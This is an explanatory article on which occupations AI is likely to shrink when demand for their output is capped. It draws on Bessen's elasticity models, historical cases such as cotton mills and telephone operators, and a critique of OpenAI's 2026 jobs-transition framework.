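# Which jobs AI is likely to cut where demand is capped, and how a backlash could shape AI regulation

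## What is capped demand, and why does it decide who loses work?

Capped demand is demand for a product or service that grows little or not at all when its price falls. Economists usually call it price-inelastic or saturated demand. AI lets each worker produce more in the same time, which can add or remove jobs depending on demand. Firms need more staff if lower prices bring in many new orders, but they can manage with fewer if customers already buy about as much as they can use.

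Suppose AI doubles what a bookkeeper and a software developer can each finish in a week. A building firm needs its books closed once a month and its accounts in order at tax time. If the monthly close costs half as much, the firm still wants only one a month, so its bookkeeper has time to serve a second firm. But many firms want software they have decided they cannot afford, and at half the price much of it becomes worth building.

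The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment in the two groups to move in opposite directions. In *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, it projects that employment will fall 6 percent between 2025 and 2035, from 1,532,400 jobs, because software lets fewer employees do the same amount of work. In *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, it projects 10 percent growth from 1,905,400 jobs over the same period. Recent job postings are consistent with that growth. Software development postings on the job site Indeed rose 14 percent in the year to April 2026 (Fortune, 2026), and the Indeed Hiring Lab found their share of all postings rising in most of the large developed economies it analysed, though not in Germany or France.

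These figures do not isolate the effect of price. The Bureau credits part of the growth in software jobs to AI products, connected devices and spending on security, all of which would raise demand for software even if its price did not fall.

### Why exposure does not predict job loss

A task is a single piece of work, such as matching a payment to an invoice. An occupation is a bundle of tasks that employers pay one person to do. Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Displacement is the loss of jobs in an occupation because AI does the work or lets fewer people do it.

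Exposure figures measure how much of a job's work AI could affect, but people often read them as displacement figures. Alex Imas complains in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that people who hear a job is "80% exposed" picture 80 percent of it disappearing. A widely cited 2023 paper by Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock estimated that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of around 80 percent of US workers, and at least half of the tasks of roughly 19 percent. It counted a task as directly exposed if a language model could cut the time it takes by half or more. This doesn't tell us whether the employer will then want the same number of tasks done or three times as many.

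The Bureau of Labor Statistics also warns that exposure implies nothing about job loss, productivity, wages or the probability of automation. In August 2026 its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* combined five existing data sets to sort every occupation the Bureau projects into four groups, from low to very high exposure. The categories only rank occupations against one another, and they do not separate AI that helps a worker from AI that replaces one. Some of the five data sets are theoretical scores based on AI no more capable than that of mid-2023, which was much weaker than the AI now in use.

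Exposure is also too common to show who will lose work. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that around 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies are exposed to AI. Predicting who will lose work requires knowing at least two more things about each occupation.

Two factors besides exposure to AI help decide who loses work. The first is human necessity, a legal, physical or relational reason why a person must stay in the job even if AI can do its cognitive work. Court reporters rank near the top of some exposure measures, yet most jurisdictions still require a human to certify each transcript, as Richmond (2026) points out in *The AI jobs transition framework*, a study from OpenAI's economic research group. The second factor is how customers respond to a lower price. This matters even where a person must stay in the job. The law may require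 a lawyer, but if each lawyer can handle far more work and clients bring little more of it, the profession still shrinks. Richmond found almost no correlation between how exposed an occupation is and how strongly demand for its output responds to price. The estimates of that response came from a language model, GPT-5.4, so the result is rough, but it suggests that ranking occupations by exposure would be a poor guide to which ones lose the most jobs.

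### The basic formula

Price elasticity of demand is the percentage rise in the quantity bought for each one percent fall in price. If a 10 percent price cut leads customers to buy 15 percent more, the elasticity is 1.5. Economists often put a minus sign in front because price and quantity move in opposite directions. Demand is inelastic when its elasticity is below 1 and elastic when it is above 1. Capped demand has a low elasticity, and a strict cap means an elasticity of zero.

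Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, uses the example of cloth to show the link from elasticity to jobs in a few lines of algebra. Let L be the number of workers and A their productivity, the amount each one produces, so that output is A × L. In a competitive market, the price settles at the labour cost of one unit, w / A, where w is the wage. Customers buy a quantity D at that price. Output must equal what customers buy, so L = D / A.

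If A rises by one percent and the wage stays fixed, the price falls by one percent, and customers buy more by a percentage equal to the elasticity. Each unit also needs one percent less labour, so employment changes by (elasticity − 1) percent, which is zero when the elasticity is 1.

That rule holds for small productivity gains. Larger gains compound, so when productivity doubles, the number of workers is multiplied by 2^(elasticity − 1). An occupation that starts with 100 workers producing 100 units ends up as follows.

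| Price elasticity of demand | Units sold after productivity doubles | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed demand) | 100 | 50 |
| 0.3 | 123 | 62 |
| 1 | 200 | 100 |
| 1.6 | 303 | 152 |

AI has the same effect on each worker in every row, but half the occupation loses its work in the first row, while the occupation hires 52 more people in the last. Faster progress in AI widens this gap, reducing employment in occupations with capped demand and increasing it, at least for a time, where demand is elastic.

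The formula assumes that firms pass their savings on to customers. A firm with little competition can leave its price unchanged and keep the savings as profit. Customers then have no reason to buy more, so even an occupation with highly elastic demand loses workers.

### What caps demand

The most general cap on demand is that customers already have what they need. In Bessen's model, a buyer has many possible uses for a product, each worth a different amount, and buys enough for every use worth more than the price. Cloth for a first set of clothes, for example, is worth much more than cloth for curtains. A price cut brings in many new uses when the price is high and only the most valuable ones are served, but few when the price is already low.

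In a simple case of this model, there are 100 possible uses whose values are spread evenly between $0 and $100. At a price of $80, customers buy 20 units and the elasticity is 4. At $20, they buy 80 units and the elasticity is 0.25. If each worker makes one unit when the price is $80, and productivity then doubles three times, the price drops to $40, $20 and then $10. Customers buy 60, 80 and then 90 units, and the number of workers goes from 20 to 30, back to 20, and then down to about 11.

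The elasticity of demand for a product changes as the product gets cheaper, so rising productivity can increase employment in an occupation for years and then reduce it. Bessen argues that American textiles, steel and cars followed this course. He warns that services with elastic demand today, such as finance and health, could do the same if AI cuts their costs quickly. The same could happen to software.

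Other caps have nothing to do with how much customers would like. Richmond lists several in the instructions that told the language model when to keep its elasticity estimates near zero. They are therefore assumptions of the study and not findings, but most have a plain reason behind them:

- A law may set the amount. A company that must file one annual return files one, whatever the filing costs.
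- Events outside the market may set the number of cases. Cheaper claims handling does not cause more car crashes, and a cheaper fire service does not cause more fires.
- An organisation may need a fixed number of people in a role, such as one head teacher for each school.
- A public budget or an insurer's payment rules may limit what anyone can buy.

The last of these is a looser cap than it looks. If a city spends a fixed sum on a service and the price halves, the city gets twice as much of it. This is an elasticity of exactly 1, and employment holds steady. The effect on jobs therefore depends largely on whether the savings are spent on more of the service. Jobs are lost when the city decides it has enough and cuts the budget as the cost falls.

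### Where the formula breaks down

All of this assumes that AI makes workers more productive without replacing them. If AI takes over every task in an occupation, demand for its output no longer protects workers' jobs, because, as Bessen says, "there isn't any demand for humans". In 2019 he thought such cases would be rare for ten or twenty years, since AI then failed at so many of the tasks people do. That forecast was reasonable at the time but is much less safe now.

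The number of tasks in a job affects how close it is to this point. If a job has twenty tasks and AI takes one, the employer still needs a person for the other nineteen. Imas adds that this changes what firms choose to automate. Spending $10 million to automate one task of twenty saves some time, whereas spending it on the only task left saves the whole wage. He worries about long-haul truck drivers for this reason, although they score low on most exposure measures. Partial automation can also raise the pay of workers who stay, because they spend the time they save on the parts of the job that AI cannot do. Their pay can rise even when there are large layoffs because demand is capped.

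*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which AI workers compete with people for whole positions. At a demand elasticity of 1.5, where the simple formula predicts more jobs, unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points, more through reduced hiring than through layoffs. The rise was 0.7 points at an elasticity of 4 and close to zero at 8. These numbers depend on how the modellers set up the market, and I would not rely on any one of them. The order of the results still matches the formula, since unemployment rose least where demand was most elastic, but the break-even point lies well above 1 once AI can fill a position by itself.

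### One occupation and the whole economy

Job losses in one occupation need not reduce total employment. A firm that pays less for bookkeeping can spend the savings on something else, which supports jobs elsewhere. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), productivity growth can destroy jobs in some sectors and regions while total employment rises, because households may not want more cars or fridges as they grow richer but tend to buy more health care. The review also notes that economic models of AI based only on production functions leave out demand.

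The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) show total US employment growing by 3.5 percent, or 5.9 million jobs, between 2025 and 2035, while office and administrative support occupations lose 752,100 jobs, the largest loss of any major group. The growth in total employment is weaker evidence than it appears, because the Bureau assumes full employment in 2035, which rules out a general shortage of work, and assumes that technology will advance at about its historical pace. Bengio and colleagues report that economists disagree about total employment, partly because they disagree about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people can. If it does, the spending that moves elsewhere may not create work for people there either.

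Even on the optimistic view, the gains and losses fall on different people. When demand is fully capped, customers get the same service for less, and the entire saving is wages that someone no longer earns. A building firm saves a modest sum on its accounts, while a bookkeeper loses a salary. A new job for a nurse practitioner is little help if the bookkeeper can't train for it or move to where it is. Bengio and colleagues write that governments find it hard to keep the productivity gains while preventing the job losses, because both often come from the same uses of AI.

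People in that position have a reason to ask for political protection, even if national employment is healthy. How much they get will depend on how many of them there are, whether they live close enough together to sway elections, and whether they blame AI or something else. Rules meant to save office jobs may or may not reduce the dangers that most concern AI safety researchers, such as catastrophic misuse of the most capable models or the loss of human control over them.

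## When has automation cut jobs, and when has it added them?

Automation has both added and cut jobs, often in the same industry. During the nineteenth century, American cotton mills raised hourly output per worker nearly thirtyfold, while consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold. Based on those two figures alone, the mills needed about three times as much labour. Productivity kept rising in the twentieth century, but employment fell. Mills weaving cotton and synthetic cloth had more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Over the same years, the number of production workers in primary steel fell from more than 500,000 to 100,000.

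Bessen (2017), in *Automation and Jobs*, the longer study behind the 2019 chapter, offers one explanation for both the rise and the fall.

### Why an industry gains jobs and then loses them

Bessen's picture of a buyer with many uses for a product leads to a formula for the elasticity. Line up all the uses by value, and let F(p) be the share of them worth less than the price p. Customers then buy 1 − F(p) of everything they could ever want. Let f(p) measure how many uses sit right at that price, the ones that a small price cut would bring in. The elasticity works out as:

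elasticity = p × f(p) / (1 − F(p))

Two things lower the elasticity as a product gets cheaper. Customers already buy it for more of their uses, so the bottom of the fraction is larger and each new use adds a smaller percentage. A 1% price cut also takes off less money. On a $100 product it is a dollar, which makes more new uses worth buying for than a cent off a $1 product. The remaining term, f(p), can move either way, but Bessen proves that for four common distributions (normal, lognormal, exponential and uniform) the elasticity is above 1 at high prices and below 1 at low ones. In the earlier example of 100 evenly spread uses, it drops below 1 when the price falls below $50.

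Even if tastes don't change, steady technical progress first adds jobs and then removes them, because the elasticity starts above 1 and ends below it. According to Bessen's column *Automation and jobs*, the average adult had one set of clothes in the early nineteenth century. By the middle of the twentieth, most people had full closets and also used cloth for curtains and furniture.

Economists had usually explained the decline of factory work in other ways. William Baumol argued in 1967 that sectors with faster productivity growth tend to lose their share of jobs. But in the nineteenth century work moved towards cotton mills, even though productivity grew 3 percent a year there and only 2.3 to 2.6 percent in grain farming. Others pointed to rising incomes, since people spend a smaller share of their money on necessities such as clothing as they grow richer. That fits the late twentieth century,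 but nineteenth-century Americans bought cloth as if it were a luxury. Prices also changed much more than incomes. Between 1810 and 2011, real income per head rose thirtyfold, while output per hour in cotton textiles rose more than eight-hundredfold.

### What the estimates show, and where trade breaks the fit

Bessen fitted the model to long runs of American data. He measured output in physical units (yards of cloth, tons of raw steel, cars and trucks) and added net imports to get consumption per person. He then tried to explain that consumption using labour productivity alone.

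| Product | Elasticity at the start | Elasticity at the end | Variation in consumption explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) | 99.3% |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) | 98.2% |
| Cars and trucks | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) | 98.4% |

Productivity in cotton textiles grew by about 2.9 percent a year from 1820 to 1995. With population and income held constant, the formula implies that this growth would add 3.3 percent more jobs a year at the starting elasticity and cut 2.8 percent a year at the final one.

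Bessen calls the elasticities "very rough estimates". The close fit is less impressive than it looks, because consumption and productivity both rose for most of the period and a smooth curve through two rising series will usually fit well. A quadratic curve with no theory behind it explained about 98 percent of the variation in cotton and steel, though only about 90 percent in cars. It also shows the elasticity falling in all three industries, so there is strong evidence that demand became less elastic, but weaker evidence for Bessen's explanation of why.

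Bessen's model can also separate the effect of technology from that of trade. American textile mills had 350,000 production workers in 1950 and lost 334,000 of those jobs by 2011. Without allowing for imports, the model predicts a loss of 238,000 jobs, or 71 percent of the actual loss. In steel, it accounts for 80 percent of the 450,000 jobs lost. Trade, the recession and changes in taste must explain the rest.

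Bessen's model explains only about a third of the 104,000 textile jobs lost between 1995 and 2011. The mills lost their customers when American clothing makers collapsed under foreign competition. Imported cloth was not the main cause, since it came to just 8.9 percent of domestic production in 2005. Bessen's measure of cloth consumption leaves out shirts sewn abroad from foreign cloth, so he ends his cotton estimates in 1995. Similarly, he ends his steel estimates in 1982 because imports of machinery and metal goods then began to rise quickly.

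Bessen also tested the idea on computers. If demand for manufactured goods is closer to its cap than demand for other things, computers should harm factory jobs more than other jobs. He compared computer use and job growth across 227 industries between 1984 and 2007. Outside manufacturing, computer use was associated with job growth about 1 percent a year faster. Inside manufacturing, it was associated with job losses of about 3 percent a year. These results are not very stable. The gain outside manufacturing was statistically weak in the basic comparison, turned negative when Bessen compared each industry only with itself over time, and was strong again in another version. Manufacturing did worse in every version, though not always by a significant margin.

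### Bank tellers and telephone operators

The number of people in an occupation does not always track sales of the product they help to make. Bank tellers are the standard example of an occupation that survived automation. Cash machines took over part of tellers' work, but the usual explanation is that they also made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches. The arithmetic is the same as for cloth. If each branch needs a third fewer tellers, banks must open 50 percent more branches to employ the same number of tellers.

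Teller jobs did eventually decline. The Financial Times columnist John Burn-Murdoch argues that they fell more steeply once smartphones let customers bank without visiting a branch, according to the property news site GlobeSt. This is his interpretation, not a measured effect, but it points to something Bessen's formula leaves out, which is that tellers can lose work when customers find a substitute for the branch, however cheap the branch becomes. In a more extreme case from Bessen's data, American firms built 538,000 carriages, buggies and sulkies in 1914 and 34,000 in 1921, as buyers turned to cars.

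Burn-Murdoch also points out that the same tool can cut demand for one job and raise it for a related one. In the 1980s, spreadsheets reduced demand for bookkeeping clerks and increased it for accountants and analysts.

Automation cut telephone operators' jobs even though the telephone business was booming. Before dial telephones, an operator connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. About 2 percent of all working women in the United States did this job in 1920, and nearly 190,000 operators worked in the telephone industry by 1930. According to *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021), growth pushed AT&T, the dominant telephone company, to automate. Each new customer made calls harder to connect by hand, because the number of possible connections rises with the square of the number of subscribers. An area with 45,000 lines has more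 than a billion possible connections. According to one account from 1930, the company would soon need most of the young women in American cities if it kept growing at the same rate.

Dial telephones let callers connect their own local calls. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2020) used company archives and thousands of newspaper articles to date each city's switch to dial, then compared census records for cities that had and had not switched. In a city that switched, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 percent and did not recover. The new equipment had only modest effects on prices, so it gave people little extra reason to make calls. Even a steep price cut would not have saved the jobs, because local calls no longer needed an operator. The remaining work, such as long-distance calls, information and emergencies, went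 to older and more experienced women.

Young women who entered the labour market after the switch were as likely to have a job as those who entered before it. They became typists, secretaries and restaurant workers, at similar or slightly lower wages. This adjustment worked less well in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression, when fewer other jobs were open to them.

The women who already worked as telephone operators did worse. Ten years later, those in cities that had switched to dial service were less likely to be working than those in cities that had not, and those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations. Some of the older ones left the workforce altogether. Historians usually cannot follow women from one census to the next because so many changed their names at marriage, so Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees built by amateur genealogists to trace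 more than 27,000 operators.

### When AI replaces the worker

An elasticity of 1 is the break-even point only if the technology makes workers faster, as it nearly always did in the past. Bessen traced the 271 occupations in the 1950 census to 2010 and found only one, elevator operator, whose disappearance he could attribute largely to automation.

Firms can also buy AI instead of human hours. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) gives examples of high and low elasticity. Live translation software can replace an interpreter at a public event, so the elasticity is above 1. An anaesthetist needs monitoring equipment during surgery, and the equipment is little use without the anaesthetist, so the elasticity is below 1.

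Cheaper AI affects employment in two opposing ways. It lowers the price of the product, so customers buy more, which creates work for people. It also leads firms to use more AI and fewer people for each unit they sell. A standard result in labour economics is that employment rises only if the elasticity of demand for the product is greater than the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour.

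Suppose AI makes up a quarter of a firm's costs and its price falls by 10 percent. The product becomes about 2.5 percent cheaper. If the elasticity of demand is 2, customers buy 5 percent more. If the elasticity of substitution between AI and human labour is 5, the firm uses 12.5 percent less labour per unit, so employment falls by about 7.5 percent even though demand is elastic. Where AI is a perfect substitute for the worker and costs less, the job is lost at the old wage however elastic demand is.

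*Displacement Is Endogenous* illustrates this limit with a simulated labour market of 300 people and 25 firms, in which AI workers cost 70 percent of the human wage. Each firm hires the cheapest adequate applicant and dismisses a person when the wage saving over twelve periods covers the cost of firing. The runs fall into three regimes of elasticity: low (1.5), intermediate (2) and high (4 and 8).

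| Elasticity of demand | Positions without AI | Positions with AI | Fewer people in work | Rise in unemployment (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 245 | 291 | 21.6 | 7.2 |
| 2 | 250 | 312 | 12.2 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 263 | 349 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| 8 | 277 | 367 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Firms expand in every row, but AI fills about a third of all positions whatever the elasticity. At an elasticity of 1.5, firms add 46 positions, far fewer than AI fills, so people lose jobs. At 8, they add 90, which is enough to keep nearly everyone employed.

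The simulation's parameters are made up, and it can't represent capped demand because its pricing rule only works for elasticities above 1. In the closest case, where firms cannot change their number of positions, unemployment rises by 23.7 points. Surprisingly, unemployment rises more when AI costs more. It rises by 9.2 points if AI costs the same as a person and by 4.1 if AI is 30 percent cheaper, because at the higher price firms have less reason to expand and AI still fills many of the openings. This result depends on the assumptions that AI applies for vacancies every period and that human wages stay fixed.

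### When tasks depend on one another

In many jobs, a failure in one task can spoil the rest. A cook who gets one step of a recipe wrong may ruin the dish. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models such jobs by multiplying the quality of each task instead of adding them. The name comes from the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, an example the economist Michael Kremer used in 1993 to make a similar point about production.

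Suppose a worker has four tasks and four hours, and the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it. Output is the product of the four qualities, so spending one hour on each task gives 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. AI then takes over the tasks one at a time, doing each as well as the worker did at first.

| Tasks done by AI | Worker's hours on each remaining task | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
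| 1 | 1.33 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | No worker | 1 |

Output rises because the worker puts the freed time into the remaining tasks, and the better quality there multiplies the output of the whole job. With one task automated, output rises as long as the AI does that task at least 42 percent as well as the worker did. This higher output is why pay can rise after partial automation.

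The gain runs out when few tasks are left. A person who spends all four hours on the last task reaches a quality of 4. Once AI can do that task better than 4, keeping the person lowers output. A firm may let the person go sooner, because that also saves the wage.

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores which add up the risk to each task will overstate displacement when tasks depend on each other. They also find that firms may automate several tasks at once even if AI improves smoothly. In a related result, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) find in *Chaining tasks, redefining work* that productivity gains are uneven when AI can carry out several steps in a row. These theoretical models explain how a long period of rising pay could come before a sudden loss of jobs, but they do not show how often this will happen.

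Even when automation makes each worker more valuable, a cap on demand can reduce the number of workers a firm needs. In the table, a worker whose job is half automated produces four times as much. If customers want no more than before, a firm that had 100 such workers needs only 25. If the elasticity of demand is 1.6, it needs about 230.

### How long demand stays elastic

Bessen limited his forecast to ten or twenty years because, after that, AI might replace whole occupations and elastic markets might saturate. He expected only a modest decline in elasticity within that period because businesses had already used computers for accounting and lending for decades, and he thought much of the new AI would serve the same purposes.

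That time frame depends on the speed of progress. Bessen argues that faster technical change creates jobs faster while demand is elastic, but also makes demand stop being elastic sooner. By a rough calculation from his fitted curves, the elasticity of demand fell to 1 in cotton after productivity had risen about ninefold from its 1810 level, and in steel and cars after a roughly sixfold rise. At the average rates of productivity growth in cotton and steel, such rises take about 75 years. If AI doubled output per worker every three years, they would take eight to ten years, and a market could go from highly elastic to capped within the period that Bessen treated as safe.

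Several things could slow this down. Prices fall only as far as AI reduces the total cost of a product, and many products include materials, buildings or human work that AI does not affect. Organisations also change slowly. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in 1919 and replaced its last manual exchange in 1978, although the technology dated from 1889. According to Feigenbaum and Gross, the company first had to redesign telephones, numbers, directories and billing, which it had built around operators, and the machines paid off only in larger markets. Firms will still have to rearrange work around AI, although the software needs no new exchange buildings.

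New products could also keep demand elastic for longer. Bessen notes that people who predicted mass unemployment from technology in the past failed to foresee its major new uses. This is a good reason to doubt any precise date for saturation, but it does not help an occupation whose own service has run out of new buyers.

The speed of this cycle matters to workers as well as forecasters. Employment in cotton mills grew for about a century before it declined, so many people could spend an entire career there while employment was rising. If the same cycle took ten years, people hired during the boom would still be in mid-career when the jobs disappeared. They would be like the telephone operators who already had the job when the dial arrived, rather than the younger women who could choose other work.

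## Which occupations combine AI exposure with capped demand?

Data entry keyers, bookkeeping clerks and customer service representatives are the strongest candidates. AI can do much of their work, no law requires a person to do it, and businesses may have little reason to buy much more of it at a lower price. Researchers have measured how much time AI saves in some of these jobs but have hardly measured how buyers respond to price, so the claim that demand is capped relies on reasoning and estimates from a language model.

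Most of those estimates come from Richmond's framework, which OpenAI published in April 2026. It covers 921 occupations and nearly all US employment.

### How OpenAI sorts jobs into four groups

Richmond sorts occupations with a flowchart of three questions.

1. Can AI do a large part of the work? Richmond takes the 2023 exposure scores by Eloundou and co-authors and weights each task by the time it takes. The cutoff is roughly 15 hours of strongly AI-applicable work in a 40-hour week. Occupations below it go into a group with "less immediate change".
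2. Would AI reduce the number of workers? Richmond supposes that workers become 10 percent more productive at the tasks AI can help with, then sets the labour this saves against the labour that any extra output needs. If the extra output needs more than AI saves, the occupation joins a group that could grow.
3. Could the work go on with much less human involvement? If a person must stay, Richmond expects the job to reorganise, possibly with fewer workers. If not, the job is at higher risk of automation.

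OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives example occupations for each group. Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026), an early news report on the study, has more examples.

| Group | Share of US jobs | Example occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Higher automation risk | 18% | Data entry keyers, bookkeeping clerks, customer service representatives, telemarketers, proofreaders |
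| Likely to reorganise | 24% | Lawyers, accountants, financial analysts, human resources specialists |
| Could grow with AI | 12% | Tutors, mental health counsellors, personal financial advisers |
| Less immediate change | 46% | Electricians, plumbers, roofers, home health aides |

Capped demand can also cut jobs in the group likely to reorganise, although the 18 percent figure gets most of the attention. Together the two groups account for 42 percent of US jobs.

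The two lists classify some large occupations differently. Axios puts software developers in the group that could grow and teachers in the group with less immediate change. Nine days later, OpenAI gave both as plausible examples of jobs that will reorganise. Richmond's own estimates put developers among the occupations with the most elastic demand, which fits growth better than reorganisation.

The framework does not count customers' preference for a human as human necessity, so it places customer service representatives at higher risk. Richmond notes that many people still prefer to speak to a person. If that preference lasts, the framework overstates the risk to these workers.

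The European version, *The AI jobs transition framework for the EU* (Richmond, 2026), gives the cutoffs in more detail. An occupation counts as exposed if AI could help with at least half of the work. It counts as reorganising if the work doesn't require a person but the predicted job loss is under 0.5 percent. Under these rules, 14 percent of European jobs are at higher risk. That total depends on the chosen cutoffs, and a small change in an estimate can move an occupation from one group to another.

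The exposure scores are also old. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, point out that scores calculated in 2023 became a central input to the debate on the future of work. In Richmond's example, the scores treat training users and meeting managers as the less exposed parts of a software developer's job, but AI can now do both in some formats. Newer scores would probably move some occupations out of the group with less immediate change.

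### Why capped demand alone is not the danger

Firefighters have some of the least elastic demand in Richmond's estimates, but AI can do very little of their work. A rough extension of the basic formula shows why both conditions matter. For a small improvement in AI, the percentage change in employment is about:

share of work time that AI affects × productivity gain on that work × (elasticity − 1)

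As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose AI makes people 10 percent faster at every task it can help with. If it helps with 80 percent of a bookkeeping clerk's time and the elasticity of demand is 0.3, employment falls by 5.6 percent. If it helps with 5 percent of a firefighter's time and the elasticity is zero, employment falls by 0.5 percent. If it helps with 80 percent of a software developer's time and the elasticity is 1.6, employment rises by 4.8 percent. The largest losses need both high exposure and a low elasticity.

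### Where the elasticities come from

Richmond built a profile of each occupation's tasks and activities from O*NET, the US government's database of what workers do. The language model first identified what the occupation produces. Richmond then asked it to estimate how much more of this output people, firms and governments would want over the next two to three years if its price fell by 10 percent and its quality stayed the same.

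The descriptions of this method are inconsistent. The model is GPT-5.4 in the main text but GPT-5.4-mini in an appendix. Another appendix describes "structured rules" for job titles and descriptions. Richmond promised a technical appendix with robustness checks.

OpenAI also has an interest in the result. It sells the tools that would automate the work, and a finding that most jobs are safe for now helps it with workers and regulators. Morningstar covered the study under the headline *Even OpenAI's top economist thinks the AI job apocalypse is overstated*. Some of the policies OpenAI bases on the study, such as encouraging adoption in occupations that could grow, would also bring it customers. But Richmond names occupations at risk, calls for early-warning systems, and says elasticity is the least directly observed part of the framework. OpenAI's interest is a reason to check the study's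 numbers, and several of them do not hold up well.

Richmond modelled this approach on *GPT as a Measurement Tool* (Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer, 2026), a study that OpenAI supported. The study tested GPT on more than 1,000 tasks that people had already labelled, such as rating how strongly a speech favours innovation, and found its ratings generally indistinguishable from those of human raters. That is good evidence that GPT can read a text as people do, but little evidence that it can predict how much more bookkeeping work firms would buy, because the answer is not in the text.

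A check against human judges would have the same limit. *Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) used a language model to score more than 19,000 work tasks by how far they consist of producing a first draft as opposed to judging one. The scores had a correlation of 0.81 with the average rating from four people who rated a sample of the tasks without seeing the model's scores. This kind of check works for descriptions of tasks, but for elasticities it would show only that people and the model make similar guesses. Testing those guesses requires evidence of what buyers do when prices fall.

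The model's elasticities for teachers run from 0.3 to 0.45. Richmond calls these estimates largely consistent with the literature, but the published figure used for comparison is 0.72, well above that range. The comparison is also unsound because the published figure measures something different.

The published figure comes from *Oligopsony and Collective Bargaining* (Angerhofer, Collard-Wexler and Weinberg, 2025), which studied public schools in Pennsylvania, not in Wisconsin as Richmond writes. It measures how many fewer teachers a school district hires when teachers' pay goes up. The paper assumes that each district divides a fixed budget between teachers and other things, such as buildings, computers and other staff, so its 0.72 reflects how readily districts swap teachers for something else. Richmond wanted to know how much more schooling people would buy if it were cheaper, and the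 number of children limits that. Because these are different quantities, comparing the model's estimate with the published one can't show whether the model was right about teachers.

**Home health aides.** Richmond lists these workers with firefighters among the occupations with the least elastic demand, but gives them an elasticity of 0.8. That is about twice the estimate for teachers and above the median of about 0.7 that Richmond later reported for European occupations. There is some support for a figure below 1. Autor and Dorn wrote in 2013 that demand for manual work is often fairly inelastic, and the model's estimates for childcare workers (0.7) and for maids and cleaners (0.8) are also below 1. But this shows only that the estimates fall on the expected side of 1, which does not help rank one occupation against another.

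**Customer service.** In the European study, demand for customer service representatives is "unit elastic" (an elasticity of about 1), so by the basic formula their employment should hold steady. Richmond still puts them at higher risk. The sorting rule uses separate model estimates of the labour that AI saves and the labour that extra output needs, so an occupation's elasticity does not determine its group. The placement may still be right, because an elasticity of 1 is too low to protect jobs where AI can replace the worker outright, as the simulations of AI workers showed.

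These errors matter most for occupations with an estimated elasticity close to 1. An occupation with an estimate of 0.9 could grow or shrink, but if the estimate for data entry is 0.2 and the true figure is 0.5, data entry loses jobs either way. The European median is 0.7, so a modest error would probably change the prediction for many occupations.

### Does ChatGPT use confirm the groups?

Richmond tests the framework against ChatGPT usage data and reports that use is about three times as high in the jobs at higher risk as in those with less immediate change. There are three problems with treating this as independent support for the framework.

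Richmond may have already used the same data to form the groups. Richmond writes in an appendix that observed use "defines the scale of possible change" and that the combined measures sort occupations into groups. If so, higher use in the at-risk group partly results from how Richmond defined the group. The main text also lists current AI use among the framework's questions, but the flowchart leaves it out, and the European rules measure exposure only by what AI could do. Richmond does not make clear which description applies to the American figures.

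The difference in use also mostly disappears after allowing for how much of each job AI could help with. The last column below is the second figure divided by the first.

| Group | Work time AI could help with | Work time that ChatGPT use reaches | Share of the potential in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher automation risk | 90.0% | 23.8% | 26% |
| Likely to reorganise | 67.1% | 14.9% | 22% |
| Could grow with AI | 72.4% | 22.7% | 31% |
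| Less immediate change | 27.4% | 6.4% | 23% |

People use ChatGPT more for the work of at-risk jobs mainly because AI can do more of that work. Use is almost as high in the jobs that Richmond expects to grow, so it doesn't show which occupations AI will shrink and which it will expand. Unemployment doesn't confirm the grouping either, since it has not risen faster in the at-risk group than in the others.

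Finally, Richmond does not know what jobs ChatGPT users have. The study sorts work-related messages by task and assigns each task to the occupations that usually do it. A marketing manager's request to tidy a spreadsheet may therefore be counted as AI use by data entry keyers. Axios went further than the data when it reported that workers in vulnerable jobs "are already using AI" at three times the rate of others. A later study, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, looked at business users who had given their department and role. Only 21.8 percent of their work messages concerned tasks from their own occupation. Another 16.8 percent concerned tasks from a different occupation, and 61.5 percent were generic, such as writing emails.

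### What economists have measured

*AI Productivity and Labor* (International Center for Law & Economics, 2026) reviewed studies of writing, customer support, software development, accounting, law and translation, and found that AI cut the time to complete tasks by 15 percent to more than 50 percent. Less experienced workers gained the most. If AI halved the time needed to provide a service and the price also fell by half, customers would have to buy twice as much of it to keep everyone employed.

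There is much less evidence on whether they would. Law has the longest record. Mabry took up the question in *A Note on the Elasticity of Demand for Legal Services* in the 1970s, when critics accused American bar associations of using minimum fees to fix prices. The elasticity mattered because higher fees raise lawyers' total income only if demand is inelastic. Schroeter, Smith and Cox (1987), in *Advertising and Competition in Routine Legal Service Markets*, estimated the elasticity of demand facing single firms for three routine services in 17 American cities. Demand across the whole market is less elastic, because a firm that cuts its fees alone can take clients from its rivals, but it can't when AI makes every firm cheaper.

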